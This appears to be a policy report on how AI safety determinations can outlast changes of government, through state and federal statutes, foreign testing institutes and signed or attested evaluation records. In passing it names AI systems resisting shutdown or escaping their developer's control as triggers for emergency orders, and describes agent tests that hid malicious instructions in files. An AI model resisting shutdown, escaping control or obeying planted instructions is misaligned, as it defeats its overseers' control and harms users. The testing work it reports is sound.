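Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found similar requirements in many American and foreign proposals. The law makes developers keep publishing evidence, which is useful whoever is in office. No California official decides whether a model is safe, so a later governor would have no determination to reverse.

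New York's RAISE Act became weaker after legislators passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

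Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect, while the same governor, Jared Polis, was in office. The act would have required developers and users of AI in decisions about jobs, housing or loans to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then, as Gaikwad and colleagues note, replaced it in May 2026.

A statute is probably easiest to change after it passes but before it applies. During that period, companies that expect new costs have a strong reason to lobby, few people have benefited yet, and no regulator has a record to defend. Once the duties apply, companies have already paid for much of the compliance work and gain less from repeal.

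### Federal attempts to override state law

State laws also depend on Congress, which can preempt (override) them with federal law but has so far declined to do so for AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the administration tried and failed twice that year to attach preemption to other legislation.

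In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot override state law by order, so he relied on lawsuits, conditions on federal money and requests to agencies. For example, he asked the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on what AI models may output. Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* reported in the spring that the FTC had not done so, which left states unsure whether their laws would hold.

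State laws are a useful backup when federal policy changes. If a new president ended federal testing, developers covered by SB 53 would still have to publish their safety reports. A federal statute that replaced the state laws would remove that backup, and safety requirements would then depend on whether future federal officials enforced the statute.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of the main AI safety bills by early December 2026. They will all lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

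The least ambitious approach is to codify CAISI. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) shares its title with a 2024 bill that would have established the office in statute. Codification would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the office, but it would do little to protect its test results. Testing under the 2024 bill would have been voluntary and would not have led to any approval, and the results would have had no expiration date and no legal effect. A later director could have contradicted an old evaluation without giving reasons, and a court would probably have had no final agency action to review.

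A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most fully developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, and LegiScan lists it as pending in committee.

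The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department, but no official would have to approve a model before release. The auditor would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety measures were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to report it.

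This is a sensible way to treat findings about a fast-changing product, because the findings would last only as long as the evidence supported them. Private auditors would also be less exposed to elections than officials are. But a new under secretary of commerce could influence them through their licences. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if, for example, new technology had made the auditor's methods obsolete. A hostile official might use that ground against an auditor whose findings were inconvenient, though the APA's protection for licences would probably apply.

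The bill would also preserve more evidence than current federal testing does. Developers and auditors would have to keep complete reports and supporting material for at least five years, longer than a presidential term, and developers would have to publish redacted versions.

Section 8 would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but it would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding with the facts and reasons, and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding on current facts. Every order would have to state what would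 lead the secretary to lift it.

Had these rules applied when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, Commerce could still have acted within hours if it judged the danger imminent and catastrophic. But it would have had to describe the problem with reasonable precision, offer Anthropic a hearing, and publish its reasons when it lifted the order. The courts would still have been little help to Anthropic. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds.

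The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed in any other way. The clause would rule out some uses of export controls, but an official could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

Under the bill, a new secretary could drop a finding of danger without explaining the decision in writing. Rescinding an order early would require a written explanation, but letting it lapse would take at most 90 days and require only a notice to Congress. Members of the public who thought the model was still dangerous would then probably have no decision to challenge in court.

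The states would lose much of their own role under the bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill aims to preempt. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal duties on reporting and audits, which would help if a later administration lost interest in enforcing them. But their cases would have to stop if the federal government sued over the same violations, so a lenient federal settlement might shut the states out. Only the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order.

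Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act defines the subjects it preempts and leaves states free to protect children and to regulate how people use AI. It also drops the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees could lose their jobs for reporting a dangerous incident to the government.

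### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Anthropic draft

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. It would also give the secretary of homeland security emergency powers to order a shutdown or a milder step after deciding that a serious incident had occurred, such as a system resisting a shutdown instruction or unintended behaviour killing at least ten people.

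The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review. The secretary would have to report to Congress on the reasons for the order, but would not have to give any for lifting it. The order would have no expiry date. A company that fixed the problem after three months would have no formal way to ask for the order to be lifted, and a new secretary could keep or drop it at will. One provision would help later governments by requiring the company to preserve the model's weights and operating data, so that officials could examine the system again long after the people who shut it down had left.

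Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

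Anthropic's draft bill differs from the other bills mainly in that a court would decide. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would judge every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

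A court's finding of danger would probably be the most durable of any in these bills, because a new president could not revoke it. But it would also be the hardest to get, because the government would have to prove its case while people went on using a model it believed was dangerous. Hashim attributes the draft to a company that wants to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. Anthropic's experience in 2026 does give it good reason to want a judge involved, but a law could involve a judge without making the executive wait for a ruling before acting.

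Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company's draft bill did not include everything it wanted in law, as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino also promised to revise the wording on preemption. Disagreements with Anthropic held up a separate Senate bill, according to *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (Newsquawk, 2026).

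| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Federal court, on Commerce's petition |
| Ground for restricting a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident has occurred | Foreseeable, imminent risk from listed causes |
| Reasons for lifting the restriction | Written reasons, or none if it lapses | None required | The court's own ruling |
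| Court review | Final orders only, under the arbitrary-and-capricious test | D.C. Circuit, with no test stated | The court decides afresh |
| Expiry | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None | Probably when the court lifts the order |

### Writing a statute that lasts

The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to give reasons for its determinations, which would prevent a government from reversing one without explanation. The secretary could act first and explain within 45 days, which addresses the usual objection that writing reasons takes time when a danger is urgent. It is harder to stop officials from inventing reasons for a decision they have already made. To prevent this, the bill would require the secretary to apply any relevant test methods that the department has published, but a secretary who published none would escape that requirement.

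Expiry dates help prevent people from relying on outdated results. But they also let a government undo a determination by doing nothing, as with the 90-day orders, and they create work for auditors, who may already be scarce. Expiry is riskier for the law itself than for the results produced under it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the main developer duties in Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft would have ended after three years. If Congress had passed that draft in late 2026, the duties would have expired in the first year of the next presidency, and opponents would only have needed to block a renewal. It would be better to let the findings expire but keep the duty to produce new ones.

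A regulator also needs money and staff to do what the statute requires. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. OMB had to issue guidance under the AI in Government Act by September 2021 but did not do so until March 2024. The FRONTIER Act would charge developers fees, but only enough to run a register of companies. Broader fees would protect the regulator from budget cuts but could make it dependent on the industry it oversees. They would not help if its leaders did not want to spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funds from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, yet in February 2025 its new acting director told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

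Court review helps developers more than it helps the public. A company that loses access to its market can nearly always sue, while someone who fears a model the government has cleared may lack standing, as the doctors who challenged mifepristone did. Judges may also know little about AI and tend to defer when officials invoke national security. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* suggests that Congress, too, should be able to override restrictions on models. That would rarely work against a determined president, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can override the executive only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

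The hardest choice is how much to specify in the statute. If legislators write the criteria themselves, a new government cannot change a determination by changing the criteria it rests on. But fixed criteria for AI go out of date quickly. California, New York and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 order. Developers have since trained larger models, and better methods now get more capability from the same computing power. A model below that threshold may now be more dangerous than the ones legislators had in mind.

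LawAI, a legal research institute, considers computing thresholds an excellent first filter but recommends combining them with tests of what models can do. It also advises legislators to state a law's purpose, require periodic reviews and choose a capable body to keep the rules current. Anthropic's draft has no such body. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so Congress would have to pass a new law each time the old one became outdated.

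When a law lets officials update its criteria, a new government can change those criteria by appointing new officials. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so a later administration could shrink the law's coverage but not extend it to smaller models that turned out to be dangerous. The under secretary would have to aim the threshold at developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and a court could check whether it met that requirement. Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would redefine every year which companies and systems are covered. California's SB 53 is more cautious, since a state department recommends updates but only the legislature can make them.

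The EU's approach seems the most promising. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III without a new law. It can remove a use only if that use no longer poses significant risks and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. The European Parliament or the member states can veto additions and removals. To loosen the rules, the Commission would therefore need evidence as well as political support. However, the duties that depend on the list will not apply until December 2027.

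## Recognition by other countries: aircraft certification and the network of AI institutes

A new government can change its own country's laws and certificates, but not another country's. A safety determination may therefore last longer if authorities abroad have accepted it or have reached the same conclusion from their own tests. Aviation regulators have long done both. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which accepting a foreign certificate went wrong.

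### How American and European regulators accept each other's certificates

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, a regulator must certify that its design meets safety standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for Boeing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it for Airbus. Under an agreement in force since 2011, each agency then "validates" the other's certificate for its own market instead of starting again. The FAA's *U.S. - European Union Safety Agreement* classes the agreement as an executive agreement, so the Senate did not have to approve it.

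How much the second agency checks depends on the product. Some approvals count in both systems as soon as one agency grants them, according to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*. For others, the second agency issues its own approval without repeating the technical work. With a new type of aircraft, it examines selected parts of the design, such as unusual features, and relies on the first agency for the rest. The two agencies plan to accept more of each other's findings without further technical review.

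The FAA and the European Commission chair a joint board that oversees the agreement and decides by consensus, so neither side can extend the agreement alone. But Article 15 preserves each side's power to act alone against a danger, and the annex on flight simulators, which Lexaris reproduces, states that nothing in the annex limits that article.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA accepted the certificate before the end of the month. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. False readings repeatedly triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

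An international panel later found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had tested it properly. Regulators elsewhere had therefore relied on a finding that the FAA itself had not fully checked, and recognizing the certificate had quickly spread the mistake to their countries.

China and Indonesia grounded their aircraft on 11 March, the day after the second crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA (2020) followed on 12 March. The FAA announced the same day that its review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada acted on 13 March, and President Trump announced the American grounding a few hours later, after investigators had found new evidence linking the two crashes.

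The regulator that had certified the aircraft was thus among the last to ground it. The FAA had a principled reason for waiting, since it wanted data before it acted and the other regulators had little data. But an agency that has certified a product may also be reluctant to find it dangerous, because it would have to admit its own mistake. Foreign regulators can have their own motives. China was in a trade dispute with the United States when it grounded the MAX, and did not clear the aircraft until December 2021, more than a year after the FAA.

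### What EASA checked for itself

Within days of the grounding, EASA set four conditions for the aircraft's return, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. Investigators had to sufficiently understand the two accidents, EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory, pilots had to be adequately trained, and EASA had to complete its own design review. About 20 EASA experts worked on the aircraft for about 20 months. They reviewed MCAS and the rest of the flight controls, and ran their own flight tests and simulator sessions.

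The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020. EASA invited public comments on its proposed conditions for 28 days and cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies* (2021) notes that Brazil and Canada had also acted by then. EASA largely agreed with the FAA about the repairs, but explicitly let pilots switch off a false stall warning that had distracted the crews, and temporarily banned autopilot use in certain high-precision landings. It also got Boeing to promise further improvements.

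Few countries could have afforded that second review, but it gave Europe a finding that did not depend on the FAA's. Even if American officials had cleared the aircraft a year earlier for political reasons, airlines could not have flown it in Europe until EASA agreed.

Patrick Ky, EASA's executive director, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had led the agency to become less and less involved in projects the FAA approved. He said EASA would now judge American aircraft more independently, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). But the two sides kept the agreement. Boeing and Airbus both need to sell across the Atlantic, so either government would hurt its own manufacturer by ending it.

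That shared interest doesn't keep politics out of certification altogether. In January 2026 Trump threatened to decertify Canadian-made aircraft because Canada had not yet approved several American Gulfstream business jets.

### The network of AI institutes

Governments have no comparable agreement for AI. The closest equivalent is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which institutes from nine countries and the European Commission launched in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its mission statement (2024) described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. No member has to accept another's results, and a good result in one country does not let a developer sell a model in another.

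The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced that Britain would coordinate it, and described the new name as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The United States, which had already renamed its own institute, remained a member. A sceptical government can more easily stay in a network that compares methods than in one that promotes safety rules, but the members of a network that compares methods also promise each other less.

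The network's joint tests show how hard it is to get the same result in different countries. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public sets of questions. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on school mathematics problems and on a reading test that included some unanswerable questions:

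| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after checking | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores differed because the institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different methods to extract the final number from its text. They found this only by sharing their code and reading the outputs together, after which most of the gap disappeared.

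The gap in reading scores, by contrast, arose because the American team had improved its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the others gave it basic instructions. Both approaches are legitimate, since one measures what a model can do with help and the other measures what it does for an ordinary user. But a government that wanted to dismiss a foreign result could cite the gap of nearly ten points as proof that the foreign testers were wrong. That claim would be hard to rebut without a record of how each team ran the test.

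### The third joint test

The network ran a second exercise in February 2025 and a larger third one on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, which had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file it had to read. Other AI models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that these judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually by being too lenient. Two countries that used different AI judges could therefore report different safety scores for the same behaviour.

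Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the part on cybersecurity. They started from identical settings and gave two models ten attempts at each challenge. In one set of 79 challenges, one model had both successes and failures on 57% of the challenges, and the other had both on 49%. A country that ran each challenge only once could therefore get a noticeably different score from another country by chance. The uncertainty stopped shrinking much after about five attempts, so the institutes could make their results more comparable with little extra work by running each challenge about five times.

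The United States did not take part in this exercise, but the testers used software written by CAISI to run one of the two sets of cybersecurity challenges, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). CAISI had put its code online, so its partners could keep using it, a modest example of technical work outlasting a government's participation.

The published accounts contradict each other, though. In its online summary, the British institute reported that making the models' outputs more random hurt "Model F" and hardly affected "Model E", while Seah and colleagues found the reverse. Outsiders can't rerun the test to settle the matter because the network did not name the models.

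In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings testers use and how they score answers. It builds on an American document from NIST. The guidance should reduce accidental differences between countries' evaluations, but it does not commit any country to act on another's findings.

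### Britain's access to American models

The British institute is the most important foreign tester of American models. A Conservative government founded it in 2023, and it has continued under two Labour prime ministers. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle, 2025). The institute gained a team on criminal misuse but kept testing advanced models. The government said in a parliamentary debate that the institute would test them "wherever they come from" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

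Most of the leading models come from the United States, and their developers share them voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to secure American systems before developers shared them with partners. An official also explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

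There is a reasonable case for some delay, because if a model can find unknown flaws in American computer networks, officials will want time to repair them before more people have access to the model. But the request removed an independent check at the stage when testers could still influence a release.

The American administration reversed its position less than three weeks later, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The administration had stopped and restored access within a month, so a new one could presumably do the same.

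The day after Narayan announced the restored access, Conner was still unsure whether the unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 limits sharing with foreign governments. The official who defended the September request called having the American review come first "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests that some rule or practice already existed, though it may not have been part of the framework. The October decision settled what developers may do for now in Britain's case, but not what the framework's text requires or whether institutes in countries such as Japan or Canada would get the same treatment.

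### Treaties and later governments

A treaty would be a more formal promise than an access arrangement, but it may not bind a later government for long. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change twice and left it twice:

| President | Decision | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | Joined on 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Trump | Announced withdrawal on 1 June 2017; gave formal notice on 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
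| Biden | Rejoined on 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump | Ordered withdrawal on 20 January 2025; gave formal notice on 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

The agreement's exit clause slowed the first withdrawal. A country could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect for it, and then had to wait another year. The United States therefore did not leave until the day after the 2020 election, and was out for only 107 days. By 2025 the three-year restriction had expired, so Trump had to wait only one year after giving notice.

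Obama had joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, which made it easy for Biden to rejoin. Senate approval would have made joining harder, but might not have prevented an exit. The Senate had approved the 1992 climate convention that underlies the agreement, and Trump ordered withdrawal from that too in January 2026. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president needs the Senate's consent to leave a treaty.

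A treaty also did not guarantee that the government would comply. In April 2025, while the United States was still a party to both agreements, it missed the deadline to submit its annual report on greenhouse gas emissions. EPA staff had already prepared the report, so the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, was able to obtain it through a freedom-of-information request and publish it.

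The main treaty on AI does not yet bind anyone. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Britain and the United States, then under Biden, signed that day. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three member states.

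Signing a treaty commits a country to little more than not undermining it while deciding whether to ratify. The country can end even that duty by announcing that it will not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the International Criminal Court's statute. Even if the AI convention came into force, it would do little for individual safety determinations. It requires countries to manage AI's risks to human rights and democracy, but not to accept each other's test results. The EU has declared that it will meet its obligations concerning private companies through its own AI Act.

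More ambitious agreements look unlikely soon. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to pursue common safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. But Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

### Promises and shared evidence

A promise between governments lasts when both would lose by breaking it. The aviation agreement has survived three changes of American president even though the Senate never approved it, just as it never approved the Paris Agreement. Trade in aircraft seems to protect it. In AI testing the two sides depend on each other less equally, because most of the leading developers are American and Britain needs their models more than the United States needs British tests. Britain can offer expertise and a well-funded institute, but these give it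 only modest bargaining power.

Shared evidence depends less on anyone keeping a promise. If institutes in three countries have tested the same model and kept their results, a new government in one of them can't erase the results held by the other two. Disagreement between the institutes can also reveal an error that a single tester would miss. When the original determination is wrong, as it was with the 737 MAX, testing by several countries protects the public better than recognition does.

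But a foreign institute can't gather evidence about a model it has never received, so the September request would have weakened this protection as much as leaving a treaty would. Institutes also need to test the same version of a model and be free to publish what they find, because a secret report held by three governments is of little use to anyone else.

Foreign findings also have no legal force in the United States. An American agency can ignore a British evaluation unless Congress requires otherwise. If someone submitted the evaluation during a rulemaking, the agency would have to address it under *State Farm*, as it would any other significant evidence, but most AI testing involves no rulemaking.

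A government may also reject the finding as interference. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on the dispute over British testing, reports that Trump has said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The objection has some force, because American voters cannot remove British officials, and a foreign regulator may want to help its own industry or slow a rival. A government that let foreign findings decide what its companies could sell at home would also be giving up a decision for which voters hold it responsible.

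EASA decided only whether the 737 MAX could fly in Europe, and Boeing met its conditions because European airlines were important customers. The European Commission has some comparable power over AI, since the AI Act lets it restrict general-purpose models on the EU market. The British institute cannot keep a model out of Britain. But if its testers found serious problems in a model and a future American administration later called that model safe, their report could still give Congress, buyers and journalists a reason to question the decision, provided the developer had shared the model and the institute was free to publish.

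## Technical records: signed, attested and repeatable evaluations

A foreign institute's report may survive a change of government in Washington, but the new officials still have to trust the institute. They could rely on an old evaluation with more confidence if they could check it themselves. To do that, they need to know exactly which model the testers examined, how they set it up, which prompts they used and what outputs they got. They also need some assurance that nobody has altered the record since. Most of the tools for this come from cryptography, and software companies have used them for decades.

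### What the record should contain

The record first has to identify the model, and a product name is not enough. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, and the American and British institutes tested the second. A cryptographic hash removes the ambiguity. It is a short string, typically 64 characters, that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights, and an official who later gets a copy can compute its hash to check that it is the same model. A hash cannot recreate a deleted model, so somebody also has to keep the weights.

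The weights alone don't determine how a product behaves, so testers also need to record the developer's standing instructions to the model, the filters around it, the tools it could use, the number of attempts allowed and the maximum answer length. The record should also show whether the safeguards were at full strength, because CAISI often tests models with less than full safeguards.

The record should also include the test questions, the scoring code and the model's full answers. A later official can use the answers to rescore the test under a different rule or look for mistakes, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with their mathematics scores for Llama 3.1.

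A digital signature ties the record to the tester. The testing office holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the secret key to compute a signature from the record, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that record. The signature proves who vouched for the result, but the result may still be wrong.

After a change of government, the new officials inherit the secret key and could use it to sign an altered record with an old date. An independent timestamp makes this difficult. The office sends the record's hash to an outside service, which signs the hash together with the date and time.

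A public log offers further protection. The operator may add entries but not change them, and regularly publishes a short summary, a hash computed from every entry so far. If someone edits or deletes an old entry, the log no longer matches the earlier summary, and anyone who kept a copy of that summary can prove the change. Web browsers already use logs of this kind to catch fraudulent website certificates. A log doesn't reveal omissions, however, so an office could run five tests and log only the most reassuring. If it had to log its plan before each test, outsiders would at least notice a missing result.

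### Running the test in secure hardware

Even with a signed and logged record, a successor has to believe that the office really ran the test it described. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system in which a computer chip provides the evidence for that. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which they describe as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The owner of the machine should be unable to read or change what happens inside. An audit goes as follows:

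1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded and which public key belongs to the enclave. Nobody can extract the chip's own signing key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check that statement against the published image. The developer then encrypts the model so that only the enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with the questions and scoring code. Neither sees the other's files.
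3. The enclave hashes the files, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
4. The chip signs an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The enclave publishes this in a public log.
5. When the developer later offers the model to users, it can run it in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the log. Each answer then carries evidence that it came from the tested model.

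An official who checked the attestation years later would have to trust the maker of the secure hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype, but not the developer, the auditor or the previous government. Auditors could run the same test on hardware from several makers and let later governments choose which maker to trust, but then a flaw in any maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions. Researchers have broken into such hardware before, and a new flaw found in 2030 would cast doubt on attestations from 2026.

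Schnabl and colleagues tried the system on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared it with the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models:

| | Enclave | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens, or word fragments, per second) | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
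| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of using the enclave at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. By the prices in their table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, so the 21.7 figure seems to leave out the enclave's own overhead. A government could easily afford $5.80, but the delay is a bigger problem because 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours. They expect that GPUs with built-in secure hardware could reduce the overhead to about five times.

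Model size is a bigger obstacle, because a frontier model runs on many GPUs at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that secure GPUs could not yet share a workload, though NVIDIA, their main maker, had indicated that a future generation would. The prototype worked around this by compressing the model inside an enclave and attesting to where the smaller version came from. But the smaller version is a different model, and a government that wants to know whether the original is dangerous may not accept it as a substitute.

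Secure hardware is already used commercially for smaller jobs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model on such hardware, under a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions.

The main gap in the design of *Attestable Audits*, for a later government, is that only the overall score leaves the enclave, so that government could confirm the score but not read the model's answers behind it. The auditor could fix this by having the enclave encrypt the answers for safekeeping and log their hash.

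### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. It lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing some of the numbers that went into it, in this case the model's weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that works for many kinds of model. The developer first converts the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints, and generates a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. It then runs the test and, for each question, computes a proof that a model with the published hash gives that answer. It either bundles these proofs together or makes one more proof that reveals only the total score. Anyone with the checking key can verify the result. A user who later suspects that the developer has swapped the model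 can demand a proof for a particular answer, and the developer will be unable to produce a valid one if the hash has changed.

The proofs are quick to check but very slow to make:

| Type of model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Size of the proving key | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB | 0.03 seconds |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 16 GB | 0.42 seconds |
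| Language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 GB | 2.69 seconds |

Proving time depends on how many operations a model performs, so the language model took longer than an image generator four times its size. The language model also needs a separate proof for every token it generates. South and colleagues acknowledged that their system was too slow for frontier models.

Later systems handle much larger models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B, which has 28,000 times as many parameters as the language model in the table. At that speed, proving 300 answers of 500 tokens each would take one machine more than 12 years, although many machines could share the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a specialised system, proved an inference by the same model in 388 seconds.

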